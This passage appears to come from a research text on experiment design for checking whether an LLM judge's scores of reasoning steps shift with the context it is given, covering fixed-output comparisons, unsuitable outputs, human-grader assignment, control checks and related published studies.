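One solution is to keep the figures and change only their presentation, using an officially stamped sheet in one version and a scribbled note in the other. Another is to keep the sheet the same too and change what the grader learns about it. In both versions of this second test, the sheet gives a limit of 30 tonnes and the model concludes that the 23-tonne lorry may cross. One grader learns that the limit really is 30 tonnes, and the other that it is 25. The sheet is wrong in the second case, but the lorry may cross in both, so a difference in the scores can't come from the answer being wrong.

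Some texts are unsuitable:

- Outputs that comment on the source, such as "according to the official sheet", because the comment may fit only one context.
- Outputs that rely on a passage missing from the poor context, because the grader would be right to call those steps unsupported.
- Outputs that nearly always get a 5, because a good context can't raise the score any further.

Human graders may repeat a mark they remember, so each should see only one version of each text, assigned at random. The test then compares different people's marks for the same text, which usually vary more than one grader's would, so it needs more pairs.

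Two further checks make the result easier to interpret. The experimenter can include some outputs with a broken step, since a judge that gives everything a 4 would otherwise pass the test, and can score some outputs twice with the same context. If switching contexts changes scores much more than repeating the call does, context is affecting the judge. This is true even when the average difference is zero, because context may raise some scores and lower others.

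Three published experiments come close to this design. Tapwal and colleagues presented an identical summary under different labels, but the judges chose which summary was better. Guerra and colleagues and Dhole and colleagues also kept the text fixed, but the judges rated factual quality in one experiment and overall argument quality in the other. None of the three experiments had judges score only the reasoning steps.
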